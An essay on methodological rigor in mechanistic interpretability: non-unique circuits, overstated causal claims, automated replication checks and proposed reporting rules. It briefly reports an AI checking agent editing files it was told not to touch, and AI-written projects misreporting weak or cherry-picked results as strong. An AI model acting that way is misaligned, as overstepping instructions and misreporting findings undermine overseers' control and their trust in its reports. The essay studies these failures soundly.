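Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim and consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a single forward pass, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. It is still uncertain what to replace the activation with and what else to hold fixed, and they also stress that a necessity claim has to specify both.

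*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the uniqueness gap matters for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The study combined published options for the search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed into 15,840 settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how many components are involved.

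Two randomly chosen settings led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement, with 41.1 percent of the total, was that the early layers were responsible. The second most common, with 28.5 percent, was that the late layers were responsible. Fixing the metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but only to 59.4 percent.

Careful researchers would avoid some of this disagreement. About a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were about 51 percent accurate, close to guessing between two names. Differences in size also inflate the disagreement rate. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the rate fell to 27.1 percent. But that figure includes circuits with 5,000 or more edges. Those all led to the same statement, and so did random sets of edges that large. Between 100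 and 2,000 edges, circuits of equal size still disagreed 43 to 58 percent of the time. The study covers one model and one task, but its results are a good reason to write "a circuit" instead of "the circuit".

### How often papers overstate their evidence

Lin and Liu audited papers for what they call "validation metric substitution", which is offering a score such as faithfulness or an ablation effect as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the circuit includes every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the metric reflects the property of interest. A paper on head H would commit this substitution if it cited the halved logit difference as proof that H causes refusals without stating these assumptions.

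One coder answered four questions about each of ten papers, recording passages from the main text as evidence.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and say what supports it? | 2 make one explicitly without naming the basis; 8 only imply one |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
| Does the paper test whether its claim could be false? | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no |
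| Does a validation metric take the place of stated assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

Both papers that avoided the substitution were written to expose flaws in such metrics. One was Makelov and colleagues' paper on interpretability illusions.

The audit shows that the practice occurs in prominent papers, but not how common it is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand and say that the counts aren't estimates of prevalence. They extended the audit to 30 papers, using two coders who saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. The coders' agreement (kappa) was 0.43 on substitution and 0.26 on whether papers disclosed their assumptions. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers made the substitution.

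Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers, but an abstract would rarely reveal one. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, because it shows that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. But unclear coding rules would also produce low agreement, and so would judging a paper's main text from its abstract.

Joshi and colleagues ran a larger pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5 percent of the claims, the wording implied a higher rung than the method can reach. Claude Opus 4.5 labeled the claims, with some human checking. When seven language models relabeled them from a fixed prompt, this share ranged from 34 to 66 percent.

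The rate depends heavily on how a coder reads ordinary verbs. The study's coding guide puts "encodes" on the highest rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A probing paper that used the word would therefore be coded as overstating its evidence by two rungs, yet would pass the checklist. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by writing "a linear probe can read Y from layer 12" instead. Joshi and colleagues caution that the rate is evidence about the field's vocabulary, not about whether its findings are wrong.

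### Rerunning the experiments

Careful wording doesn't help if the reported number is wrong or comes from a different procedure than the one described. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a project's report, runs its code, tries to replicate the results and tests whether they generalize. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90 percent of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80 percent failed at least one check of coherence, which includes whether the results support the conclusions.

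Some of the failures were serious. An AI-written replication of the IOI study concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's logit difference, which means that on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. In another AI-written project, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it came from the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. Among the human-written projects, one repository lacked the code for two of its paper's analyses, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open.

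A reader could catch the −4.2 percent from the report alone, but the 20-example shortcut became apparent only when the agent reran the analysis. When Bai and colleagues stopped the agent from running code, or from seeing it, its agreement with human reviewers fell from over 80 percent to about 45 percent.

The headline rates are weak evidence about published research, since AI agents wrote two-thirds of the projects. The scoring was also strict. A project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs, and the reproducibility checks covered faults as minor as redundant code. Failure rates on individual checks were lower than the headline rates. For example, 23.3 percent of projects drew conclusions without enough justification.

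Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 problems. The agent found 67 of these and 51 others. But only one person reviewed each project, and all the reviewers were on the research team. The agent also sometimes edited the files it was checking, despite instructions not to. Its findings are best used as leads for a person to confirm.

### Reporting rules proposed in 2026

Under Lin and Liu's rules, which focus on disclosure, researchers would state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. They would list their assumptions in a numbered section of the main text. They would test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it. Joshi and colleagues' seven-item checklist also covers which alternative explanations the experiment didn't rule out, and beyond which models, languages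 and tasks the claim shouldn't extend.

Barez and colleagues propose a protocol that measures stability, causal validity (necessity, sufficiency and specificity), how well a method's importance scores match real effects, how much of the behavior the components explain, and whether explanations help people. In the table below, M is the average of whatever metric the researcher chose, and the figures for H beyond the original 4 and 2 are invented.

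| Test | Formula | Result for H |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 1 − M(H ablated) / M(full model) | 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Sufficiency | M(all but H ablated) / M(full model) | 0.4/4 = 0.1, if the score is 0.4 with only H intact |
| Specificity | Effect on refusal / sum of effects on refusal and control behaviors | 2/(2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.8, if ablating H shifts two control scores by 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Sensitivity to settings (lower is more stable) | (Largest result − smallest) / mean | (2.4 − 1.6)/2 = 0.4, if three settings give drops of 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 |

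Barez and colleagues recommend comparing necessity and sufficiency with the same scores for random components of matched size.

If M is a logit difference, these tests support claims only about the logit difference. A necessity of 0.5 means that the model lost half its score without H, not that it refused half as often. If M were the refusal rate in graded responses, the same formula would support a claim about free responses. Specificity also depends on which control behaviors the researcher includes. A head that affects ten behaviors equally scores 0.1, but it would score 1 if the researcher left out the other nine.

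Each approach therefore addresses a weakness in the other. Lin and Liu's rules would require researchers to state their assumption that the logit difference tracks refusal, but not to test it. Barez and colleagues' protocol produces test results, but researchers can complete it without asking whether M tracks the behavior.

Mahale proposes a stability rule for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A company would list all the defensible ways to run its analysis and report the share that lead to the same statement. The most lenient version of the rule requires 80 percent, and the IOI circuits reached 41 percent.

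*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to reforms that psychology adopted after many of its findings failed to replicate, including pre-registration and corrections for multiple comparisons. Both would help if H was found by searching through many heads. At a 5 percent significance threshold, testing 400 heads that do nothing would produce about 20 false positives.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prefer that the field develop its rules gradually. They propose a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and draft guidelines, and revise the guidelines as evidence accumulates. They want minimal requirements so that researchers keep flexibility in everything else. They also see the guidelines as only one measure of a study's quality, because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor.

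### The case against heavier requirements

Barez and colleagues concede that their full testing protocol may require too many resources for large studies and that its thresholds for success may be arbitrary. Strict standards could also exclude most current work. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction. None clearly meets all three.

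The strongest case for an exemption is exploratory work, which Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish from confirming a finished circuit. A researcher who screens hundreds of heads to find ten worth studying doesn't need graded responses for each head, because later tests can eliminate the false leads. *Attribution Patching*, a post about a fast approximation to activation patching, defends the method as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous techniques to test. Google DeepMind, whose use of proxy tasks Joshi and colleagues dispute, also allows for exploratory projects.

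Descriptive claims need fewer checks than causal ones. The claim "A probe on layer 12 detects harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.95" requires held-out data and sensible baselines, but no evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects. Lin and Liu's rules apply only to papers that use causal language, and Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work. Lin and Liu also acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate that lengthens papers without clarifying their claims.

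These are good reasons not to require every test in every paper, but they don't justify wording an exploratory result as a confirmed one. Lack of space isn't much of an excuse either, since in Joshi and colleagues' pilot the wording went beyond the method about as often in abstracts (53.3 percent of claims) as elsewhere (52.9 percent). Changing "H controls refusal" to "ablating H halved the logit difference between 'Sorry' and 'Sure' on 100 harmful requests" takes no extra compute and lets the next researcher see which experiment is still missing.
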